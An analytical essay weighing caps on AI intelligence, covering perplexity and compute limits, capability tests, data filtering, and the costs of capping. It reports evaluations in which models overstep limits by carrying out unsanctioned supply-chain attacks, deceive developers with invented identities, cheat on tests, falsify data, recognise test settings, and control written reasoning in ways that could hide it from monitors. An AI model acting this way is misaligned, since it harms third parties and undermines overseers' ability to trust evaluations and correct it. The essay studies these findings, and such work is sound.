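People who worry about superintelligence expect a very intelligent system to fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues tested whether models fail this way or by behaving inconsistently. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its errors into bias (consistent errors) and variance (errors that change from run to run). They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

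Suppose a coding model passes a test in eight runs out of ten. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error, which is the average squared distance from a perfect score, is 0.2. The average score of 0.8 is 0.2 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance. Incoherence is variance's share of the error, 0.16 ÷ 0.2, or 80%. A model that passes only one run in ten has an error of 0.9, a squared bias of 0.81 and an incoherence of 10%.

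Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. The difficulty of long tasks doesn't fully explain this, because among runs on the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, even though they scored about as well.

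As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Combining several attempts or giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a harmful goal. If they are right, limiting how long a system works without supervision would address the problem more directly than capping its intelligence.

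One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that, in the example with one test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding also becomes more "incoherent". This can't explain the difference between long and short runs, but it may explain part of the effect of model size on the hardest questions.

The measure also compares separate runs, but a single run can do serious harm. If a model attacked an innocent company in 29% of runs and did nothing wrong in the others, the same arithmetic would make its errors 71% incoherent, even though each attack might be patient and well organised.

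### How often systems deliberately break limits

That 29% is close to a real result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often models carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. These attacks corrupt software that other people will later install. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the method. AISI gave each model a simulated hacking challenge with a specified target and counted how often it attacked anyone else, such as open-source maintainers. According to OpenAI, the challenges were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no attack reached a real system.

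GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, which it does to see the full range of a model's behaviour (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The figures therefore don't show how often the released product would do the same.

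The three models are successive OpenAI releases, and the rate rises with each one. But the figures include only completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries to attack and how often it succeeds. If both Astra and Sol had tried to attack in 30% of runs, and Astra had succeeded almost every time but Sol only one time in five, the results would have been about 29% and 6%. AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The explanation matters less for deciding whether to impose a cap, because a less skilled model completes fewer attacks either way.

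Astra was also the only one of the three that asked for permission. It usually received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. That is a 30-fold difference, whereas the rates for Astra and Sol differ by a factor of less than five. The 12% is also well below the 29.2% that AISI published later in September, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the version of the test.

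AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation. Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nobody could get hurt, the results would be much weaker evidence about real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their instructions. In one of the real cases behind the test, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

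OpenAI's own tests point the other way. The table compares the same two models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked an off-limits service planted near a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or a block in a work task | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
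| Drew a serious misconduct flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI's planted-service result is the hardest to reconcile with AISI's. Both tests gave a model a very difficult hacking problem and a forbidden shortcut. Sol took the shortcut more than half the time in OpenAI's test and Astra never did, yet Astra took it far more often in AISI's. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on this test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks and wanted to see whether the lesson carried over. Astra may have learned not to attack a vulnerable server close to the task, but not learned to leave strangers on the internet alone. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks in its test is limited evidence about other situations.

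Misbehaviour doesn't rise steadily from weaker models to stronger ones, so intelligence alone doesn't explain it. Three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation, Luna, Terra and Sol, score 55.7, 57.7 and 60.5 on a test of professional medical questions. In simulated office work, they caused harmful outcomes in 19.7%, 13.5% and 18.8% of cases, so the strongest model did about as badly as the weakest. When OpenAI gave them a policy that said when to ask for the user's approval, the rates fell to 7.2%, 5.7% and 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it.

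AISI found no steady rise in cheating either. Its testers hid a string of characters in a simulated computer system, told models how they were allowed to look for it, and counted how often the models broke the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If each model had about 475 runs, the margin of error on each figure would be nearly three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models may not differ in how often they cheat. However, the newer OpenAI models did complete more supply-chain attacks.

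The best explanation for all this is that models' reasons for breaking limits depend heavily on their training and on what the situation offers. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training at several stages to make it better behaved. People who favour removing the will to do harm can therefore cite Astra as evidence that a much more intelligent model can also be less troublesome. OpenAI, which sells Astra, ran most of those tests, but it also published the AISI results that contradict them.

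Intelligence has a clearer effect on how far people can trust good behaviour in a test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, and Sol's did in 2.8%. Astra still drew 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such signs. But OpenAI could exclude only tasks in which a model had written down its suspicions. OpenAI also asked models to follow odd instructions about their written reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. On reasoning of moderate length, Astra did so 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could, if it had a motive, leave out what its supervisors were looking for.

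Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into the same problem. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra so often said it was being tested. This supports the argument that a cap on intelligence should be set below the level at which tests stop working, though it doesn't show that Astra hid anything.

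### The worst a system could do

The evidence that more intelligent systems are more dangerous is strongest for the worst harm they could do. In the same system card that describes Astra as better behaved, OpenAI rates it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

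AISI tested something close to this in late 2026 with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate sections for office work, management and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software to detect attacks. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Each model started on a separate machine without a login and had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section. The test measured only ability, because the models were told to attack.

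Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs could come from a true success rate as low as 78%, but not from luck alone. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

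The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evade a capable security team.

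Even so, one model always failed this test and its successor always passed it. MCAS could only do what its connection to the tail allowed, whoever was flying. How much Astra can do from a networked computer depends on which other systems it can break into, and its makers can't list those in advance. Capping models at Sol's level would have prevented this ability, whatever goals later models had. But OpenAI says that models before Astra carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so the cap wouldn't have prevented everything.

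The worst case also depends on how well people and software defend the systems an AI could attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt them. If defenders improved faster than attackers, a more intelligent system could be less dangerous than a weaker one was a few years earlier. The paper gives no units for measuring either side, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

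A cap may therefore cause more frequent small accidents but lower the chance of a very large one. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a year. A capped agent makes a mistake in one task out of a thousand, and each mistake costs $100, so the company loses $100,000 a year. A more intelligent agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, so the company loses $10,000. But suppose the more intelligent agent could also, very rarely, do a billion dollars' worth of damage that the capped one couldn't. The capped agent would be the better choice if the chance of that happening in a year were more than about one in 11,000, or about one in 11 billion per task.

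No existing test is nearly that precise. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, neither model was flagged at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if those tasks resembled real use, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 18,000, or about 55 such actions a year for the company in the example.

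## Can a cap on intelligence be measured and held?

A cap needs a number that inspectors can check and that keeps corresponding to the same level of capability. A limit that allows only modest systems this year does little good if developers can build much stronger ones under it three years later. Setting such a limit is harder for AI than for most engineering. Aircraft makers build to a specification, but Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it.

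### How perplexity works

Perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposes for common limits, comes from the basic task of a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for each token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. That average is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. For a text of *t* tokens, where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, *p*₂ to the second and so on:

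log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ) ÷ *t*

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. It is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. A model that gave half the correct tokens 0.5 and the other half 0.125 would also have a perplexity of 4, so the average doesn't show where a model is strong or weak.

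Researchers also use perplexity to determine which of two texts a model rates as more plausible. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that pairs an original scientific abstract with an altered one and counts the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

OpenAI's published scores, as listed by Free Press Journal, are easier to understand as probabilities. The third column below gives the probability that would produce the same score if it were assigned to every correct token.

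| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

GPT-4 scored only seven percentage points below a model that began to settle open questions in mathematics. The scale gave no reason to expect such a difference in ability, and Pachocki himself says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. People can therefore set a limit based on what models at each level have been able to do, but they can't use the scale to tell how dangerous a model would be at a level none has reached.

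Perplexity has advantages as a basis for a cap. A developer can measure it during training and stop the run when the score reaches the limit. It also measures gains in prediction whether people or AI systems found them. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki argues that it could serve as a shared benchmark no matter how much of the development AI systems end up doing.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

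Two laboratories can compare perplexity scores directly only if they test on the same text and split it into tokens the same way. Suppose one model treats "sunflower" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into "sun" and "flower" and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first model's perplexity on it is 4 and the second's is 2. An inspector could correct for this by dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of characters instead of tokens.

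OpenAI's own series may contain this distortion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the concern that the scores don't allow for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer method has about twice as many tokens to choose from, and they tend to be longer and harder to guess, so the change could make later models look worse than they are. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

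The choice of text is harder to standardise. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it kept out of their training. Rivals can't run the same test unless OpenAI shares the code, and they could then train on it. Other laboratories have published no equivalent figures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki concedes the problem but believes laboratories committed to transparency could find a way round it.

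Mowshowitz thinks the scores needn't be comparable between laboratories at first, because the speed at which each laboratory's own models improve matters most. Scores that aren't comparable would be enough for a rule that no laboratory may lower its own score by more than a set amount until it has shown that its safeguards have kept up. A common ceiling needs comparable scores, because 0.70 on one company's code and 0.70 on another's could belong to models of very different ability.

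A cap would also give developers a reason to do badly on the test. Laboratories now want the lowest score they can get, but a higher score would keep their next model legal under a cap. Raschka mentions that developers have to work out how much code to include in their training data. A company could include less, keep its score above a limit measured on code, and still build a model that is very strong in biology. Inspectors could make this harder by running the tests themselves on a secret collection of texts from many fields.

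### What the score leaves out

A model that predicts text better is usually better at other things too, but not always. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) tested how well models could tell true statements from similar false ones. GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters, predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than OPT-66B, which has 66 billion, with a perplexity of 7.4 against 7.6 (lower is better). But GPT-J-6B was right only 53.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for OPT-66B. The paper found a high correlation between perplexity and accuracy overall, and both models are now old and small. Still, a law banning models with a perplexity below 7.5 would have banned the less accurate model and allowed the more accurate one.

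These reversals happen partly because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose one model always ranks the correct token first but gives it a probability of only 0.4. Its perplexity is 2.5. A second model gives the correct token 0.9 nine times out of ten, but the tenth time gives it only 0.3 and ranks a wrong token first. Its perplexity is about 1.24, so it looks much better, although it makes a mistake that the first model doesn't.

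Perplexity also reflects both knowledge and intelligence. A model that has memorised the software libraries OpenAI's programmers use will predict their code better, even if it is no better at working out which new ideas will succeed.

A larger gap comes from everything developers do after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka says pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, greatly increases what the model can do without lowering its perplexity.

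For example, a model that has to answer 17 × 24 immediately may assign a low probability to the right answer, 408. If it can first write down that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it may be almost certain of 408. The network is the same in both cases. Its score on a fixed text is also the same, because that test doesn't let it write out intermediate steps.

A cap on perplexity could miss large gains in ability. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. If the industry had adopted GPT-4's score as a ceiling in 2023, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.2 with little or no change. A change in tokenizer may account for part of the similarity, but the two models differ far more in ability than in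 score. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a perplexity ceiling would restrict developers more now than it would have then.

Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low the score can go. Every text is partly unpredictable, as when a programmer names a new file, so no model can reach zero. He expects small improvements to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as scores approach the lowest possible. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a move from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same move would remove less than a quarter. A limit of 0.68 could therefore allow a modest step beyond existing models or a very large one.

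### Testing what a finished system can do

Regulators could instead base a cap on a finished system's test results, which would take account of reasoning and later training. But those results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the test.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a test of general intelligence called ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can all solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. If the law had capped scores at 80%, Astra would have been legal with the first harness and illegal with the second, and a customer could switch between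 them after an inspection.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, rates them by time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of counting those runs gave 71 hours.

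An employer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do needs the low figure. Someone setting a cap on intelligence has reason to prefer the high one, because finding a way to cheat takes skill, and a system that ignores the rules of a test may ignore other rules. But METR didn't regard the figures as robust, and lawmakers would have to pick one of them to set a legal limit.

An inspector could reduce the uncertainty by always using the best available software and counting successful cheating as success. That would give the highest reading possible at the time, but it couldn't account for software written later.

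### How a compute limit wears away

A limit on training compute avoids most of these difficulties, because inspectors can count chips and the hours they run. But compute is only one ingredient of intelligence, and developers keep learning to build more capable systems with the same amount.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) used more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen. It halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The margin of error was wide, with a halving time between five and fourteen months.

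The table applies those rates to a fixed limit, along with a sixfold yearly gain, which is slightly above the fast end of the range. The last column shows the time until a training run at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP could do what a run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP can do now.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the same compute is worth after two years | Time for 10^24 FLOP to match today's 10^27 |
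|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the range) | 3.3 times as much | 11.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 6.3 years |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the range) | 28 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times as much | 3.9 years |

The gap between the two limits amounts to about six years of progress at a threefold yearly gain. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is an example of such progress. It matched or beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, around a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

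Regulators could respond by lowering the limit every year. At a threefold gain each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after a little more than four years to have the same effect. The sixteen H100 chips that the institute's draft treaty leaves unsupervised can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. To keep the limit effective, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for equipment that a small office could own.

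These projections may exaggerate the problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements from the same period in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the total gain. Most of the gain seems to have come from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which has a larger advantage when more compute is used. If efficiency gains are generally larger in larger training runs, a strict limit would also slow the progress that makes it less effective. The institute's proposed restrictions on research into better training methods would slow that progress further, if governments could enforce them.

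Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and later evidence suggests that progress could speed up. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's perplexity scores improved much faster in 2026, and AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration would have happened under a compute limit.

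A perplexity limit is most useful when training becomes more efficient. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it much better than compute alone, because efficiency seems to account for a large part of the acceleration in AI progress. If a laboratory found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, a perplexity limit would still apply to it. But the laboratory could go on improving the model through later training and reasoning, which a perplexity limit doesn't cover. A regulator could set both limits and stop a training run when it reached either one.

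### Tools, longer reasoning and extra copies

People can also make a system more capable after it passes inspection. Lee and colleagues note that an AI system's risks change with further training, the software built around it and the setting where people use it. They add that many applications rely on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A hospital might therefore be using a different system from the one it checked.

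In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published methods for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it better or choosing the best of several answers. For each method, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, usually on particular tasks. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

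If training methods improve threefold a year, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of progress, and it comes on top of that progress. If the compute allowed under a limit becomes nine times as effective after two years, and better tools add another factor of five on some task, the limit has loosened 45-fold for that task. The review is from 2023 and draws on published results, not new experiments, so the exact factors are uncertain, but it shows that a regulator can't treat a model as finished when training ends.

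Running more copies of a model has a similar effect. If a capped model solves a certain programming problem in one attempt out of ten, twenty copies trying independently have about an 88% chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, a thousand copies have a 63% chance. Extra copies don't help if the problem is completely beyond the model, or if nobody can tell which copy was right, as with advice on a company's strategy for the next decade. They help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, as mathematical proofs can be, and break-ins too, since a stolen password either works or doesn't.

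Aguirre's limit on running a system is meant to deal with this, but it would still allow about 100,000 copies at once if each fully used one H100. An inspector would also have to decide which copies belong to the same system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a channel nobody had authorised, so the company running them might have counted them as separate systems.

### Limiting what a system knows

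Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit was a crude way to keep knowledge out of a machine. Researchers now have more precise methods that remove a model's knowledge of a particular subject and leave its general ability alone.

One method is to filter a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The automatic filter used less than 1% as much compute as the training. The resulting models did much worse on questions about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, and equally well on unrelated tests.

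The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, about as much text as 3,000 books. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the best of them. Bengio and colleagues call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove once a developer has released a model's weights.

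But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use the missing information if it was supplied, for example through a search tool. Keeping a subject from a system connected to the internet would therefore require restricting what it can look up as well as filtering its training data. The experiment also used models far smaller than today's largest. A larger and more intelligent model might work out more of the missing material from the related science it did read, so filtering may be most reliable in models whose intelligence is also capped.

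Filtering works better for some dangers than for others. Instructions for making a particular poison are a fairly distinct body of text, and a model can be a good translator or programmer without them. Skill at breaking into computers is much harder to remove, because it depends on the same understanding of software that programmers need to find and fix faults. A filter strict enough to remove it would probably remove most of the model's usefulness as a programmer.

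The other method, unlearning, trains a model to lose knowledge it already has. Unlearning would let developers correct a finished model without training another one, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested whether the information was gone or the model had only stopped producing it. Further training restored 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, even though the test was designed so that the model couldn't relearn the missing facts from the new material. This suggests that most of the information had stayed in the network.

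A model tested right after unlearning can appear to lack dangerous knowledge that it still has. Bengio and colleagues list as research priorities methods for reliably removing such knowledge and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. They estimate that models with openly released weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. If a developer releases such a model and then finds dangerous knowledge in it, they can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

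## What a cap on intelligence costs

Even if inspectors could measure intelligence and hold every developer to a cap, people would go without whatever more intelligent systems could have done for them.

### Bostrom's argument about stunting

In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes stunting as a dilemma. According to the IEET summary, a system stunted too little can still overcome its limits, while one stunted too much is just another "dumb" piece of software. Bostrom adds that stunting one system doesn't stop somebody else from building an unstunted one, perhaps a little later.

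The claim about too little stunting assumes that a system can obtain what its makers withheld. A system on slow hardware would have to rent faster machines or write a better version of itself, and its makers may be able to block both. Keeping facts from a system is harder. Bostrom imagines one that knows only about peptide chemistry. Its data might imply facts about other fields, or bear on them in ways its makers don't understand, and a superintelligent system might work out still more by reasoning alone.

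Bostrom's claim about too much stunting depends on useful work taking nearly as much intelligence as dangerous work. He was writing in 2014, when there wasn't much software between the two extremes. Today's language models are between them. Hundreds of millions of people find these models useful, and so far people have been able to stop the ones that misbehaved. Nobody knows how much more intelligent the models can become before people can no longer stop them.

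A capped system may remain more useful if designers can limit some abilities and leave others alone. One commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed a household robot with a list of forbidden subjects, including chip design, genetics and programming languages. The robot could still be a good servant, but if it escaped, it would lack the knowledge it needed to break into computers. Another commenter replied that understanding structured code is probably part of general intelligence, so the robot might invent programming for itself. The filtering experiments on biological threats support the first commenter's proposal for subjects that programmers and translators don't need, but not for programming itself.

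Bostrom's point about other developers assumes that a rival is close behind and willing to go on, and that the time gained by a cap is worth little. The notes to *Superintelligence 13* question the second assumption by comparing stunting and boxing to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term if people use the time to find better solutions. A constrained system might even be useful enough to help find them.

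### A cap at the level of August 2025

METR's time horizons give an independent measure of what developers would have lost by agreeing to stop at the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025. METR estimates GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours to just over three and a half, depending on the version of its tasks. Its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours, is three to five times as long, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

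A shorter horizon mostly means more work for people. On a programming job that takes a skilled person 11 hours, Sol would succeed half the time, so it would need two attempts on average. For an agent with a horizon of two and three-quarter hours, someone would have to cut the job into four pieces. The agent would need two attempts at each piece on average, so a person would have to check eight attempts instead of two. At 20 minutes a check, that would take two hours and 40 minutes instead of 40 minutes. The real difference would be smaller, because longer pieces of work take longer to check, but some jobs can't be cut up at all.

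For mathematics and science, most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models.

| Result since August 2025 | Who reports it | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks three to five times as long | METR | METR is independent but doubts its figure for Sol |
| Break-in to the simulated Zero Energy network | AISI | AISI ran the test itself |
| Answers to long-standing mathematical questions | OpenAI | Mathematicians can check any proof that OpenAI publishes |
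| Quantum circuits for eight tasks, some at least ten times better than published ones | Anthropic | An automated evaluator scored the designs as part of the project |
| A new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography | Anthropic | Independent cryptographers assessed the threat to current systems |

With a cap, OpenAI would still have been using models that couldn't answer those mathematical questions. In September 2026 it also claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto takes that result as the best evidence that two American companies now dominate the frontier of AI.

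It is less certain that a cap would have prevented the quantum circuit improvements. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a circuit, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again with no person involved between rounds. A weaker model can also benefit from thousands of scored attempts, so a capped system might have found some of the improvements more slowly.

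Anthropic says the cryptography result has lowered its long-term confidence in parts of two standards meant to protect data against future quantum computers. Anthropic and the independent cryptographers agree that the method threatens no current system. People who design encryption want to find weaknesses before attackers do, and a cap on intelligence would slow their search. It would slow attackers too if everyone obeyed it, so it would hurt defenders most if some attackers ignored it.

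Developers also give up more progress the longer they keep a fixed cap, and the loss may grow at an increasing rate. Business Standard reports that METR found Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them. If the pace doubled every year, developers would give up three times as much progress under a two-year cap as under a one-year cap.

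The largest losses from a cap may be in the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 11,500 more deaths. A permanent cap that ruled out the treatment would mean 100,000 more deaths every year. But delaying a model's training by six weeks needn't delay a cure by six weeks. As Luuk points out, clinical trials take years, and a more intelligent system still has to wait for them.

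### Work that doesn't need the most intelligent system

Bengio and colleagues reply in the Singapore Consensus that the most advanced intelligence is "very often not needed". People commonly ask chat systems for simple facts, summaries and ideas. Matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each job would reduce risk and save computing power.

A 2025 study of ChatGPT by the economist David Deming and others, several of whom worked at OpenAI, found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for only about 4% of messages. A model from August 2025 can rewrite a letter or suggest a recipe well, so a cap at that level would have made little difference to most of these conversations.

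The study covers personal accounts and leaves out businesses that connect their own software to a model, including many of the companies that use agents for long programming jobs. It also counts messages, which vary enormously in value. Suppose a cap leaves 95% of uses unaffected, but the other 5% provide half the total value because they include drug research and repairs to critical software. The cap could then destroy up to half the value without most users noticing.

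Bengio and colleagues also concede that methods for avoiding dangerous capabilities aren't always reliable or competitive in practice. Their argument supports using weaker systems for easy work, such as answering bank customers' questions, but companies can do that without a cap. Anyone who proposes a limit on the best system still has to justify the loss in the few cases that need more intelligence than the limit allows.

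### What delays have cost developers

Anthropic once promised that if a model reached a certain threshold, the company would stop training, even if competitors did not, unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that pledge in February 2026 in favour of more flexible responses. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

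Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition makes some sense, because a company in second place changes little by stopping. But companies keep much of their progress secret, so two companies with this policy could each think the other is ahead, and neither would have to stop.

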